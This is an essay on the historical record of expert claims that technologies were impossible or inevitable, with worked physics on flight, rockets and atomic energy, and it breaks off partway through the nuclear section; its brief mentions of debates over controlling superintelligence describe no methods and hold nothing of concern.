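# The Track Record of Claims That a Future Technology Is Impossible or Inevitable

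## What it means to call a technology impossible or inevitable

An impossibility claim is a statement that nobody can ever build a technology, or make it do some particular thing. An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology or its spread is sure to come, often by a given date. Scientists, engineers and officials have long made both kinds of claim in public, and the record of both is mixed. Eminent people dismissed both aeroplanes and perpetual motion machines, but only aeroplanes have ever worked. Governments, investors and researchers decide what to fund or prepare for partly based on such claims. The words "impossible" and "inevitable" now also appear in arguments about whether people could keep control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

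The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had a rule of thumb that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is impossible is very probably wrong. Such rules for judging what experts call impossible are hard to apply because the word can refer to at least four different claims.

### Four claims under one word

- Logic rules the thing out. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can trisect every angle, a proof that Richard Lipton, in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009), calls rock-solid.
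- Physics rules it out. A machine that delivered energy for ever without drawing on any would violate the conservation of energy.
- It is out of reach with present means. A particle collider the size of the Milky Way could probe the conditions where quantum effects in gravity should matter, as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder notes in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), and nobody can build one.
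- It will not happen within a stated time. In the late 1990s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told a future backer that a reasonable-sized team could not carry out his AI project, because "it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years".

Logic and physics make a thing impossible in principle: no amount of money, time or skill will help. A thing is impossible in practice when law and logic allow it but some stated means, cost or period does not stretch to it, and there the claim lapses as soon as the means change. Yudkowsky's lapsed within a year or two. By his own account in *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), he came to think that a small organisation could begin the work with open-source software. (He later judged that plan entirely wrong as well.)

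The physicist David Deutsch defines possibility more exactly in *Constructor Theory* (2012). He counts a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could retain the ability to perform it again. A lack of knowledge or wealth does not make a task impossible. To show why the definition matters, he describes an inventor whose perpetual motion machine will not turn. One explanation is that an axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, and another is that the machine would break a conservation law. Both are true, but an inventor who hears only the first will try to fix the axle, unaware that no repair could make the machine work.

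A claim that a technology is physically impossible is only as reliable as the physics behind it. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) says that philosophers of physics usually define physical possibility relative to a theory, such as relativity or thermodynamics. Hossenfelder goes further, arguing that nobody can verify that a mathematical description of the world is true, so nobody can know that an impossibility is fundamental. She concludes that the most a physicist can honestly offer is "To our best current knowledge". She is right that we can't be certain, but someone deciding whether to invest in a perpetual motion company doesn't need certainty, and our best current knowledge about energy is very good.

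The four claims also differ in strength. A technology that is logically impossible is also physically impossible, one that is physically impossible cannot be built on any budget, and one that no available budget can cover will not arrive by next year. These implications hold in only one direction. An expert who has shown that a machine is decades away has not shown that it would violate the laws of nature, though a listener who hears the word "impossible" may think so.

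Yudkowsky's essay adds a distinction of another sort, about the speaker's grounds. He noticed that people used the word in two senses: "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms", and "I can't see any way to do that." All his own uses, he admitted, had been of the "can't see" sort. A speaker can easily make the strongest kind of claim on these weakest of grounds, and the mismatch is serious because an impossibility claim covers such a lot. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an earlier passage in which Yudkowsky observes that to call a thing impossible is to generalise over every approach that anyone will ever think of, so that a single counterexample is enough to refute it. (Yampolskiy himself sets out to show that controlling advanced AI is impossible in the sense of proof.)

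How much "I can't see any way" is worth depends on how well the speaker understands the domain. Yudkowsky says we understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will run forever. In a confusing domain, we see no solutions whether or not any exist, and in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) he suggests that a year or five of study may make the problem look less hopeless. Hossenfelder similarly holds that long effort without progress shows only that a thing is not yet possible. That seems slightly too generous to the optimist, because a century of failure by able people is decent evidence about the next ten years, even if it doesn't show that the laws of nature rule the thing out. Yudkowsky's two senses of "impossible" also leave out a large middle ground, the engineer's estimate, which falls short of proof but rests on more than a failure to see a solution.

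### Three claims under "inevitable"

"Inevitable" is just as ambiguous. Someone who calls a permanent crewed base on Mars inevitable may mean that it is certain to be feasible, that somebody is certain to build it, or that it is certain to be there by 2050.

Deutsch's theory makes the boldest general claim about feasibility, which is that people can accomplish any task that no law of nature forbids if they have the right knowledge. But he also allows that people may never perform a task that the laws permit. To argue that a feasible technology will be built, a forecaster has to add premises about demand, money and politics, including the premise that nobody with the power to stop the project will want to. People now dispute those premises in the case of AI. The essay *On Inevitability* (2026) describes the belief that superintelligence is inevitable as widespread, and argues that it is false.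 A claim that gives a date requires even more premises. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, complains that AI firms constantly announce artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) as months or weeks away.

Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that prominent debates over whether such an AI would transform society are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only superficially about the machines. That diagnosis fits the claim "somebody is sure to build it" fairly well, but it fits "it is feasible" much less well, because feasibility depends on the machine.

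The added premises lower the claim's probability. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a Mars base is feasible, 70% sure that someone will eventually build one if it is feasible, and 50% sure that it will be there by 2050 if anyone ever builds it. The forecaster should then assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%, to a Mars base by 2050, but might still sincerely call the base "basically inevitable".

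"Impossible" and "inevitable" are therefore not opposites. A base can be impossible before 2050 and still be certain to come eventually. It can also be feasible but never built, in which case both those who called it impossible in principle and those who called it inevitable were wrong.

### Numbers, and what connects them to a machine

A quantitative argument computes what a technology needs and compares that with what is available. Deutsch has a clean example, the task of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold. Relativity sets the least energy that could do it:

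E ≥ (M − m)c²

Making one kilogram of gold from half a kilogram of hydrogen takes at least 0.5 × (3 × 10⁸)² joules, or 4.5 × 10¹⁶, which is what a one-gigawatt power station produces in about seventeen months. Any proposal to do it with less energy can be rejected without examining the apparatus. But a proposal that meets this minimum may still fail for other reasons, and Deutsch presumes that no real device could come close to the limit.

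An argument of this kind may not be enough to separate correct calls from mistaken ones, because its arithmetic can be about the wrong machine. A common view is that the correct calls had such an argument and the mistaken ones lacked one. Deutsch comes close to this view when he says that people who disputed the possibility of aeroplanes, nuclear power, controlled fusion and quantum computers argued from intuition and never from fundamental theory. That is a sweeping historical claim, and it needs checking case by case.

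Laid out in steps, the argument from a law to a verdict usually runs like this:

1. Nothing that meets conditions C can do X.
2. The proposed machine must meet conditions C.
3. So the proposed machine cannot do X.

Step 1 is the law of nature or an impossibility theorem, a mathematical proof that nothing meeting stated conditions can exist. Step 2 is the bridging premise, which often goes unstated. When it is false, even a sound law or theorem leads to a false conclusion. For example, Wantzel's theorem rules out trisecting an arbitrary angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but Lipton points out that putting two marks on the straightedge makes the problem solvable. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the theorem that draughtsmen would never trisect an angle.

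Lipton's other example is the halting problem. No program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Yet one project has had good success at discovering whether a piece of software could hang an operating system. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the engineers only cared about some programs.

Quantitative arguments also need a premise connecting the calculation to the claim of impossibility. Hossenfelder reports a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter, running for the lifetime of the universe, would not register a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, and that any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. This would put quantum gravity beyond experiment only if every test had to detect a graviton. Physicists have proposed tests that do not, such as looking for slight departures from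 relativity in the light of gamma-ray bursts. Even if the calculation is correct and those tests find nothing, that would not show that quantum gravity is beyond experiment.

Proofs of impossibility in physics can also rest on an unstated premise. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti 2021) describes a 1967 proof by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula about two kinds of symmetry. The symmetries of space and time fix a particle's mass and spin, while its internal symmetries fix properties such as quark flavour. Coleman and Mandula proved, under five listed conditions, that the two kinds can combine only trivially, without mixing. Most discussion of combining them ended there. Between 1971 and 1974, three separate groups working on other problems combined them anyway, and did not mention the theorem in their first papers. They used a more general algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula had taken for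 granted, and mathematicians had known of it since the mid-1950s. The resulting theory, supersymmetry, has not been confirmed by observation, but it is the kind of theory the proof had seemed to exclude.

Dardashti argues that such a theorem establishes a contradiction between a goal and a set of assumptions, made up of physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and the framework in which the proof takes place. The goal or at least one of the assumptions must be given up, but the proof does not determine which. People tend to give up the goal because everything else looks like established science, and they can persist in this for a long time. John von Neumann published a proof in 1932 that no hidden layer of facts could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected by 1935 that he had in effect assumed his conclusion, but two physicists were still citing the proof as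 a "rather decisive answer" in 1963, three years before John Bell's rebuttal.

All this concerns theories and applies only partly to machines. An engineer cannot change the laws of physics but can nearly always choose another design, so the bridging premise is usually the one to challenge. Dardashti's conclusion also needs care because of the short list of no-go theorems he offers as independent support. The list includes only theorems that physicists eventually got around, so it doesn't show how often such theorems hold up.

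### A record that favours the mistakes

A selection effect distorts the record of claims that a technology is impossible, because people remember the famous errors and forget the correct dismissals of machines that never worked. Suppose experts call a hundred inventions impossible and are right about ninety. An anthology of blunders will print only the other ten, and its readers may conclude that experts who say "impossible" are always wrong, when the error rate was 10%.

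Failed predictions are popular enough that some of them are fake. Gizmodo's Paleofuture blog, which calls failed predictions its "bread and butter", published *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake*. The first quote on the list is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", which Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, supposedly said in 1899.

*A Patently False Patent Myth* (Sass, 1989) traces the story back to a tale about an unnamed patent official who resigned because nothing remained to invent. Eber Jeffery investigated the tale in 1940 and found no such official, but he did find a possible source. In 1843 the patent commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, told Congress that the yearly advance of the arts "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". This was a rhetorical flourish about how fast patents were multiplying, and in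 the same report Ellsworth listed the fields where he expected more of them.

The version attributed to Duell had less evidence. Sass saw it in a corporate advertisement in 1985 and wrote to ask for the source. The company named two books. One, from 1981, gave the quotation without documentation, and the other, from 1984, cited the first. Duell's actual report for 1899 is at odds with the quotation. It records growth from 435 patents in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899 and asks Congress to help inventors by improving the patent system. More recently, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole reported in *Anecdote Origin* (2023) finding no significant evidence for the story about either commissioner.

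Someone made up the sentence attributed to Duell, and someone shortened Ellsworth's. Shortening a quotation is more misleading here because it can change which claim a person made. Without a qualifier such as "with any engine now known" or "in our lifetime," a defensible remark about present technology becomes a foolish one about the laws of nature.

### The choice of cases

The cases that follow run from 1775 to 2026. They had to include both claims that proved right and claims that proved wrong, since collecting only the wrong ones would repeat what the anthologies do. Each claim also had to have an original text that a reader can trace, with its qualifications intact, and an outcome that is known or at least testable.

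The last test is not always easy to apply. We can check a claim with a deadline once the deadline passes. But a claim that something is impossible in principle can never be finally confirmed, so this report counts it as right as long as the law behind it stands and determined attempts keep failing. When the outcome is still open, as it is for the control of superintelligence, we can examine the steps of the argument but cannot yet judge whether the claim is right. Requiring a traceable text also biases the selection towards well-known people who published. Hand-picked cases, even fairly chosen ones, cannot give an error rate, which requires a large set of forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known.

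## Flight through the air and into space

Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, and Simon Newcomb, a leading astronomer, were two of the most prominent Americans to doubt that aeroplanes were possible. Both did calculations, so Deutsch's claim that the doubters argued from intuition is wrong about them. They started from a sound geometric principle, the square-cube law. When an object grows without changing shape, its surface area grows as the square of its length and its weight grows as the cube. Both concluded that engineers could not build a winged machine to carry a person, but the Wright brothers flew one in December 1903.

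### The weight of the heaviest bird

LeConte published his argument in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888. The strength of a muscle or a bone depends on its cross-section, so an animal of twice the length is four times as strong and eight times as heavy. Flying therefore gets harder with size, and at some size it must stop. LeConte looked to nature to find out where:

1. The heaviest flying birds weigh about 50 pounds, and evolution has not got past that.
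2. No engine will do better for its weight than an animal's body, so the limit for birds is also the limit for machines.
3. A machine with an engine, fuel and a person aboard must weigh 300 pounds or more.
4. So no such machine can fly.

This is a real quantitative argument, and it finds a shortfall of a factor of six. The weak point is step 2, the bridging premise, and a reader of the same magazine could have found a reason to doubt it three years earlier. Mather, in *Flying-Machines*, observed that nature does not always provide the most efficient apparatus. Fish swim in a great variety of ways, he wrote, but a ship's screw propeller is vastly more efficient than any of them, so inventors had no reason to copy a bird's wing. (Step 1 has not lasted well either. Many estimates now put the largest pterosaurs, extinct flying reptiles, at 200 kilograms or more.)

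Engines already produced more power for their weight than muscle did. A labourer can sustain about a tenth of a horsepower. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* describes a steam engine, built by the Englishman John Stringfellow in 1868, that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler. Its piston had an area of 3 square inches, worked at 80 pounds per square inch and moved 150 feet a minute, which gives 3 × 80 × 150 = 36,000 foot-pounds a minute, or slightly over one horsepower. The weight excludes water and fuel, and the power is calculated from the engine's dimensions, so the engine probably produced less power for its weight than these figures suggest, but it would have to produce far less to fall to a labourer's level.

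Then Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, measured the forces on flat plates that he whirled through the air on a long arm. He found that one horsepower could hold up as much as 200 pounds. Friction aside, a faster plate also needed less power, because it could meet the air at a flatter angle. About five years after his first article, in volume 44 of the same magazine, LeConte to his credit partly retreated because of these experiments. Few people who called flight impossible revised their view before the Wrights flew.

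### Newcomb's watchmaker

The fullest case against the aeroplane was Newcomb's *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. Newcomb allowed that physicists might one day learn to control gravity, and that his argument would not apply if they did. He asked whether invention could produce a flying machine without such a discovery.

He knew that critics would remind him of philosophers who had called things impossible that later happened. He argued that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad inference when people have long sought a particular wonder and never found it. Mathematicians had solved far more complex problems than trisecting an angle, yet trisection with the classical tools turned out to be impossible. He also asked what a wise person in 1801 would have predicted for the coming century. The flying machine would probably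 have been on the list, but the steamship, the railway, the telegraph and the telephone would not.

Newcomb was right that the invention of the telephone was very weak evidence that the aeroplane would follow, and people still make the kind of inference he objected to. But his point only removes a bad reason for expecting flight. To show that flight was out of reach, he needed an argument from mechanics, which he went on to give.

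Newcomb compared two flying machines that were identical except that one was twice as large in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing surface. Its steam engine, at the same pressure, gives more than four times the horsepower but less than eight. Thinner parts would save weight but make the machine weaker. Newcomb concluded that "the smallest possible flying machine will be the first one to be successful". He saw the same pattern in animals, where the most numerous fliers are small insects and the largest is the condor, which reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal. He added that muscle is more flexible than any motor and responds instantly to a brain.

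He then said that a man-carrying machine would require a light, rigid and strong metal. A sheet of it 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, and the metal would have to be so strong that a powerful engine made of it would weigh little. Without such a metal, he said, the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

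Newcomb's sheet would have a volume of 400 × 0.001 = 0.4 cubic metres, so to meet his weight limit the material could weigh no more than about 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre. A steel sheet would weigh a little over three tonnes. An aluminium sheet would weigh 1.08 tonnes, which is close to the limit, and manufacturers were already selling aluminium. Neither would be stiff enough, because any metal sheet that thin and wide will flop. Newcomb thought flight required a material that was both light and stiff, but only his bad design required it. Bridge builders get stiffness from depth, by holding slender members apart with struts and diagonal ties. The Wrights did the same with two cloth-covered wings, one above the other, braced with struts and wires.

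Newcomb's forecast about the watchmaker was already false when he made it. In May 1896, Langley's unmanned, steam-powered model, which weighed about 25 pounds, had flown more than half a mile over the Potomac near Washington, where Newcomb lived. The *McClure's* article does not mention the flight.

### How doubling works when speed can change

Newcomb's doubling argument leaves out speed. The force of moving air on a surface grows as the square of the speed, which was common knowledge. A table in Mather gives 0.492 pounds per square foot at 10 miles an hour, 1.968 at 20 and 7.873 at 40. For a wing at a fixed angle,

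lift = constant × speed² × wing area

Doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives it eight times the weight but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. The machine can do this by flying √2, or about 1.41, times as fast.

In a later essay, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb explained that an inclined plane will bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. But he left speed out of his argument about scaling. He imagined a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button round a room. If its dimensions were doubled, he wrote, the machine would weigh eight times as much but the air would support only four times as much, so it might carry two or three buttons but could not carry more than four.

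That holds only at a fixed speed. Suppose the first machine weighs a quarter as much as the button it carries. At a fixed speed, a machine twice the size carries three buttons, one four times the size carries four, and one eight times the size cannot lift itself. If each machine instead flies 1.41 times as fast as the one before, total lift grows eightfold with every doubling in size, as weight does, so the machines carry 8, 64 and 512 buttons and lift does not limit their size.

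The constraint is power, which is drag multiplied by speed. For machines of the same shape at the same angle, drag is a constant fraction of weight, so a machine *k* times as large needs *k*³ × √*k* times the power. The last two columns below give the power its engine would supply at the two ends of Newcomb's range, where power grows with either the area of the piston or the weight of the engine.

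| Size | Weight | Wing area | Speed needed | Power needed | Engine power (by area) | Engine power (by weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.41 | 11.3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 2 | 128 | 16 | 64 |

Newcomb was therefore right that larger machines are at a disadvantage and that a limit exists, but the square-cube law alone doesn't determine where the limit is. If a model one foot across has an engine eight times as powerful as it needs, and engine power grows with piston area, a scaled-up version has no surplus power left at 4 feet across. If power grows with engine weight instead, the surplus lasts until the machine is 64 feet across, which is easily large enough to carry a pilot. Even the lighter engines assumed in the second case may be too heavy an estimate. The inventor Hiram Maxim, who built a very large steam-driven machine in the 1890s,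 held that engines of 200 to 400 horsepower could weigh less per horsepower than engines of one or two. He agreed that structures become relatively weaker as they grow, so people trying to build flying machines knew the law and allowed for it.

By 1901, there were measurements that could be used to estimate the limit. If a complete aeroplane, with its struts, pilot and imperfect propellers, did five times worse than Langley's 200 pounds per horsepower, a 600-pound machine would need 15 horsepower. At 13 pounds per horsepower, the engine and boiler would weigh 195 pounds. A 150-pound pilot would leave 255 pounds for the wings, frame, propellers, water and fuel. That is tight, and the factor of five is a guess, so the estimate doesn't prove that the machine would fly. But it does compare what flight required with what was available, which Newcomb never did for a machine of any definite size.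 The result is near the border of the feasible, so the reasonable conclusion in 1901 was that such a machine might fly with a better engine.

### The autumn of 1903

Langley's full-sized, piloted flying machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903. Two days later, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years of continuous work together to produce a machine that really flew. The paper based this figure on a joke about how long birds might have needed to evolve wings. Despite its numbers, the estimate was not a quantitative argument, because it was not based on the lift, weight or power of a machine.

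Newcomb's second essay appeared in *The Independent* that same month, on 22 October according to Today in Science History. His preface to *Side-lights on Astronomy*, which reprints the essay as a chapter, credits it mainly to that magazine and partly to *McClure's*. He had become more confident since 1901. He wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying people long distances through the air, and he thought this had been demonstrated as completely as "any physical fact" could be. In his view, engineers would need either a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and some unsuspected force, or a way to reverse gravity.

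In the same essay, Newcomb made a concession that undoes his demonstration. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had pointed out that a builder could escape the scaling law with a design that in effect multiplied small machines. Newcomb called this "quite true" and said that his law applied only to two machines "on the same model throughout". He allowed that enough hummingbirds could carry an excursion party, and that ten thousand watch-case machines might carry a man, if anyone could work out how to combine their forces. His law was sound for machines of a single shape, but he had only the failure of past attempts to justify extending his conclusion to every shape.

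He also objected that an aeroplane stays up only by moving, so a pilot travelling at several hundred feet per second would have no way to land. Here too he had a number wrong, this time the speed. Orville Wright's telegram of 17 December, which opens the first chapter of a NASA history, *The Achievement of Flight*, reports four flights that morning from level ground, with engine power alone, at an average airspeed of 31 miles an hour, or about 45 feet per second. They were flown into a 21-mile-an-hour wind, so the average speed over the ground was only about 10 miles an hour. The pilot alone weighed more than twice LeConte's limit of 50 pounds.

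The Wrights also used a petrol engine. Newcomb had asked whether "steel, cloth, and wire" could fly by "the power of electricity or steam", which left out the kind of engine that was improving fastest. The Wrights' engine partly supports his generalisation that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they have a means their predecessors had never conceived of. Inventors before the 1870s had no practical petrol engine. But motor cars were already on the roads by 1903, so the rule was no reason for pessimism then.

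The Wright brothers' flights in December 1903 did not strictly contradict Newcomb's sentence, because he had written of flying long distances in a practicable machine and the longest flight in Orville's telegram lasted 57 seconds. Newcomb reprinted the passage in 1906 without withdrawing it. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, which contradicted the sentence even with its qualifications. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" against him.

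Inventors made pessimistic predictions too. Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1908 speech that he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. They flew in 1903, forty-eight years earlier than he had predicted. Because their 1901 glider had produced far less lift than they expected from the published tables, the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested model wings in it. They concluded that the standard constant for air pressure was much too high. The old value, which is also the basis of Mather's table, was about 0.005 pounds per square foot for each mile an hour squared, and the Wrights arrived at about 0.0033.

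### Kelvin's letter, and the trouble with balloons

Lord Kelvin, perhaps the most eminent British physicist of the time, usually appears with Newcomb on lists of people who were wrong about flight, for supposedly saying in 1895 that "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible." Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* classes this as a misquotation with no known authentic source in those words, though the University of St Andrews includes it on its mathematics history site, labelled "Speaking in 1895".

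Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* reproduces in facsimile a letter Kelvin wrote on 8 December 1896, declining to join the Aeronautical Society. Baden-Powell, an army officer who had lifted men into the air with kites, had just become secretary of the society, which was nearly defunct and had five guineas in its funds. He was inviting leading scientists to join. Kelvin replied that the kites had greatly interested him, but that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any way of navigating the air except by balloon, and did not expect good results from any of the trials he had heard of. He did not use the word "impossible" and gave no argument, which is reasonable in a note declining membership.

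Kelvin went further in a newspaper interview in April 1902, when he said that no balloon and no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. The famous sentence was apparently invented, but it is close to an opinion he held. He again gave no reason for his view of aeroplanes, so Deutsch's description fits him well. It's a pity that he has become the standard example, because Newcomb's mistake is much more instructive.

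Kelvin did have a reason for his claim about balloons, which was that no motive power could drive one through the air. This was false when he said it, because the French army's airship *La France*, powered by an electric motor, had flown out and returned to its starting point in 1884.

Mather had made a similar mistake in 1885, when he calculated the total force of the air on a balloon instead of the load on each inch of its fabric, which determines whether the fabric tears. His balloon was 40 feet across and moved at 20 miles an hour. It presented about 1,200 square feet to the air, at nearly 2 pounds per square foot, so the total force was over a ton, and he thought this would probably burst a silk bag. But gas at about 2 pounds per square foot above the outside pressure is enough to keep the front of the bag from caving in. In a sphere of 20-foot radius, that pressure stretches the fabric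 with a force of 2 × 20 ÷ 2 = 20 pounds per foot, or less than 2 pounds per inch, and good silk holds many times that.

Newcomb made a better forecast about airships once he applied the square-cube law to them, though the same law had led him to a bad forecast about aeroplanes. In 1901 he dismissed airships as carriers of passengers and freight, because a floating ship would have a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same weight and would meet a hundred times the resistance. In the later essay he noticed that doubling an airship's length multiplies its lift by eight but its resistance at a given speed by only four. He suggested that a skilled naval constructor consider a ship at least 200 feet in diameter and four or five times as long, which might outrun the fastest Atlantic liner. The *Hindenburg*, which began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, was 804 feet long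 and did outrun the liners.

### Rockets

In January 1920, the Smithsonian released a paper in which Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, proposed that a rocket could reach extreme altitudes, and possibly the Moon. The *New York Times* replied in an editorial on 13 January that a rocket would not work in empty space because it would have nothing to push against, and mocked Goddard for lacking knowledge that high schools taught every day.

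This was an appeal to a law of nature, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, but the writer had misunderstood the law. A rocket throws gas backwards, and the reaction from that gas drives the rocket forwards, so it doesn't need air to push against. Goddard had already fired small rockets in a chamber with most of the air pumped out, and they pushed at least as hard as they did outside it. These tests were a far better answer than his best-known reply, in which he told a reporter that every vision is a joke until the first man accomplishes it. An inventor of perpetual motion could say the same. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

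The same principle shows how much fuel a rocket needs. When a rocket of mass *m* throws out a little gas of mass *dm* at exhaust speed *u*, it gains speed *u* × *dm*/*m*. The gain from each kilogram of fuel therefore rises as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up all the small gains, with no gravity or air resistance, gives the rocket equation:

final speed = *u* × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation in 1903. It sets no upper limit on a rocket's final speed, and a rocket can travel faster than its own exhaust if enough of its starting mass is fuel.

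In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton, who had taught Ernest Rutherford in New Zealand, argued that shooting at the Moon was basically impossible. A projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles a second to escape the Earth, and a gram moving at that speed has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, holds less than 1,500 calories per gram, which is less than a tenth of the energy it would need to escape, even with nothing to carry.

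Both of Bickerton's figures are about right. His mistake was to assume that the explosive has to escape. A rocket burns its fuel and leaves nearly all of it behind, so a large mass of fuel can give its energy to a small payload. His own figure for nitroglycerine shows this. If all 1,500 calories per gram went into the motion of the exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Escape speed is 11.2, and the rocket equation gives a ratio of starting mass to final mass of about 24. Some 23 grams of explosive would send one gram away for good. Together they would release roughly 34,000 calories, more than double what the gram needs, and the exhaust would carry off the rest. (Nobody should build this rocket, since nitroglycerine would blow it up.)

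Actual rocket fuels give similar answers. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen produces exhaust at around 3 kilometres a second, and liquid hydrogen with oxygen reaches about 4.4. The mass ratios for escape are

*e*^(11.2 ÷ 3) ≈ 42 and *e*^(11.2 ÷ 4.4) ≈ 13

so at most about 2.4% or 8% of the starting mass gets away. Gravity and air resistance during the climb make the real figures worse.

A critic who knew the equation could have made a much stronger case than Bickerton's. If tanks, engines and frame make up a tenth of the combined mass of structure and fuel, a kerosene rocket with a mass ratio of 42 is impossible. Only 2.4% of its launch mass can remain once the fuel is gone, but the empty structure needed to hold that fuel would weigh about 11% of the launch mass. This argument is correct for a rocket that keeps all its parts. Goddard had patented a way around it in 1914 by building the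 rocket in stages and dropping each one when its fuel is gone.

If two stages each supply half the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only about 6.5. After allowing for its structure, each stage can carry about 6% of its starting mass as payload, and 6% of 6% is roughly one part in 270. So a 270-tonne rocket could send one tonne out of the Earth's reach, before losses to gravity and air. This is expensive, but it breaks no physical law and needs no new fuel. In January 1959 a multi-stage rocket burning kerosene and liquid oxygen launched the Soviet probe Luna 1, which became the first machine to escape the Earth's gravity.

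## Atomic energy and Rutherford's "moonshine"

Bickerton's former pupil Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus and later directed the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge. On 11 September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who looked to the atom for power were talking moonshine. Nine years later a team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. His remark is now a standard example of an expert dismissing something that soon happened, but how wrong he was depends on which version of the remark one reads.

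### What Rutherford said

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote Rutherford's remark with its qualifications. He called it moonshine to say that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *The Times* of 12 September, quoted in the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), included his reasoning. A proton that split an atom might release far more energy than it carried, but on average the process would not produce a net gain of energy. With these qualifications, Rutherford was saying that atomic power was impossible in practice, which was true in 1933.

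Other reports dropped the qualifications. *Nature*'s account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), applied the phrase "merest moonshine" to any hope of getting power by changing one element into another. A cable to New Zealand said that the hope of releasing the atom's energy had been "proved to be moonshine" by experiments. The Otago Daily Times printed the cable as *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), with the headline "A theory exploded", and the Stratford Evening Post printed it as *Splitting the Atom* (1933), with the headline "Scientists' hopes blasted".

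The journalists were not entirely to blame. According to A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, Rutherford told the same meeting that people could not control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent, and added, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". This forecast was hedged, but it covered all future methods. In a broadcast that the Hokitika Guardian (1933) reported in November, he again made only the narrower claim that there was little prospect of power "by these processes". He had a calculation to support that claim about existing methods, but not the forecast about all future ones.

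### The energy balance

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, used high voltages to fire protons at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei, which flew apart with about 17 million electron volts (MeV) of energy. A proton accelerated through a million volts gains 1 MeV, so the helium nuclei carried about 17 times the energy given to such a proton.

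Very few protons succeeded. In a lecture in January 1936, which Badash and colleagues summarise, Rutherford put the number at one in 10⁸. For 100 million protons of 1 MeV each, the balance is

energy in = 10⁸ × 1 MeV = 100,000,000 MeV

energy out = 1 × 17 MeV = 17 MeV

The process returned about one six-millionth of the energy supplied. To break even, one proton in 17 would have had to succeed.

Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, called this "purely a matter of marksmanship". But nobody can aim at a single nucleus, and most protons that enter a solid lose their energy to its electrons before they get close to a nucleus. The nucleus repels those that do get close, because both have a positive charge. A more powerful accelerator helps protons overcome the repulsion, but they still lose most of their energy to electrons. Rutherford's calculation was a good reason to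 reject the idea of getting power by firing protons at solid targets.

It also assumed that the experimenter must pay for every reaction separately. Suppose instead that each reaction sets off *k* others on average. One paid-for reaction then leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

reactions, as long as *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 0.9 the total is ten, and if it is 0.999 the total is a thousand. Once *k* reaches 1, the reactions continue until the fuel runs low or something stops them, and the cost of starting them hardly matters. For protons on lithium *k* is practically zero. Europhysics News (2011) makes the same point about the moonshine remark, which it calls true for a single reaction but not for a chain reaction.

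The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in the same laboratory in 1932, was a much better candidate for a chain reaction. It has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it and electrons barely slow it down. But physicists could only obtain free neutrons by knocking them out of nuclei, usually with charged particles, so the old inefficiency remained. Rutherford's 1933 calculation did not cover a reaction that produced its own neutrons.

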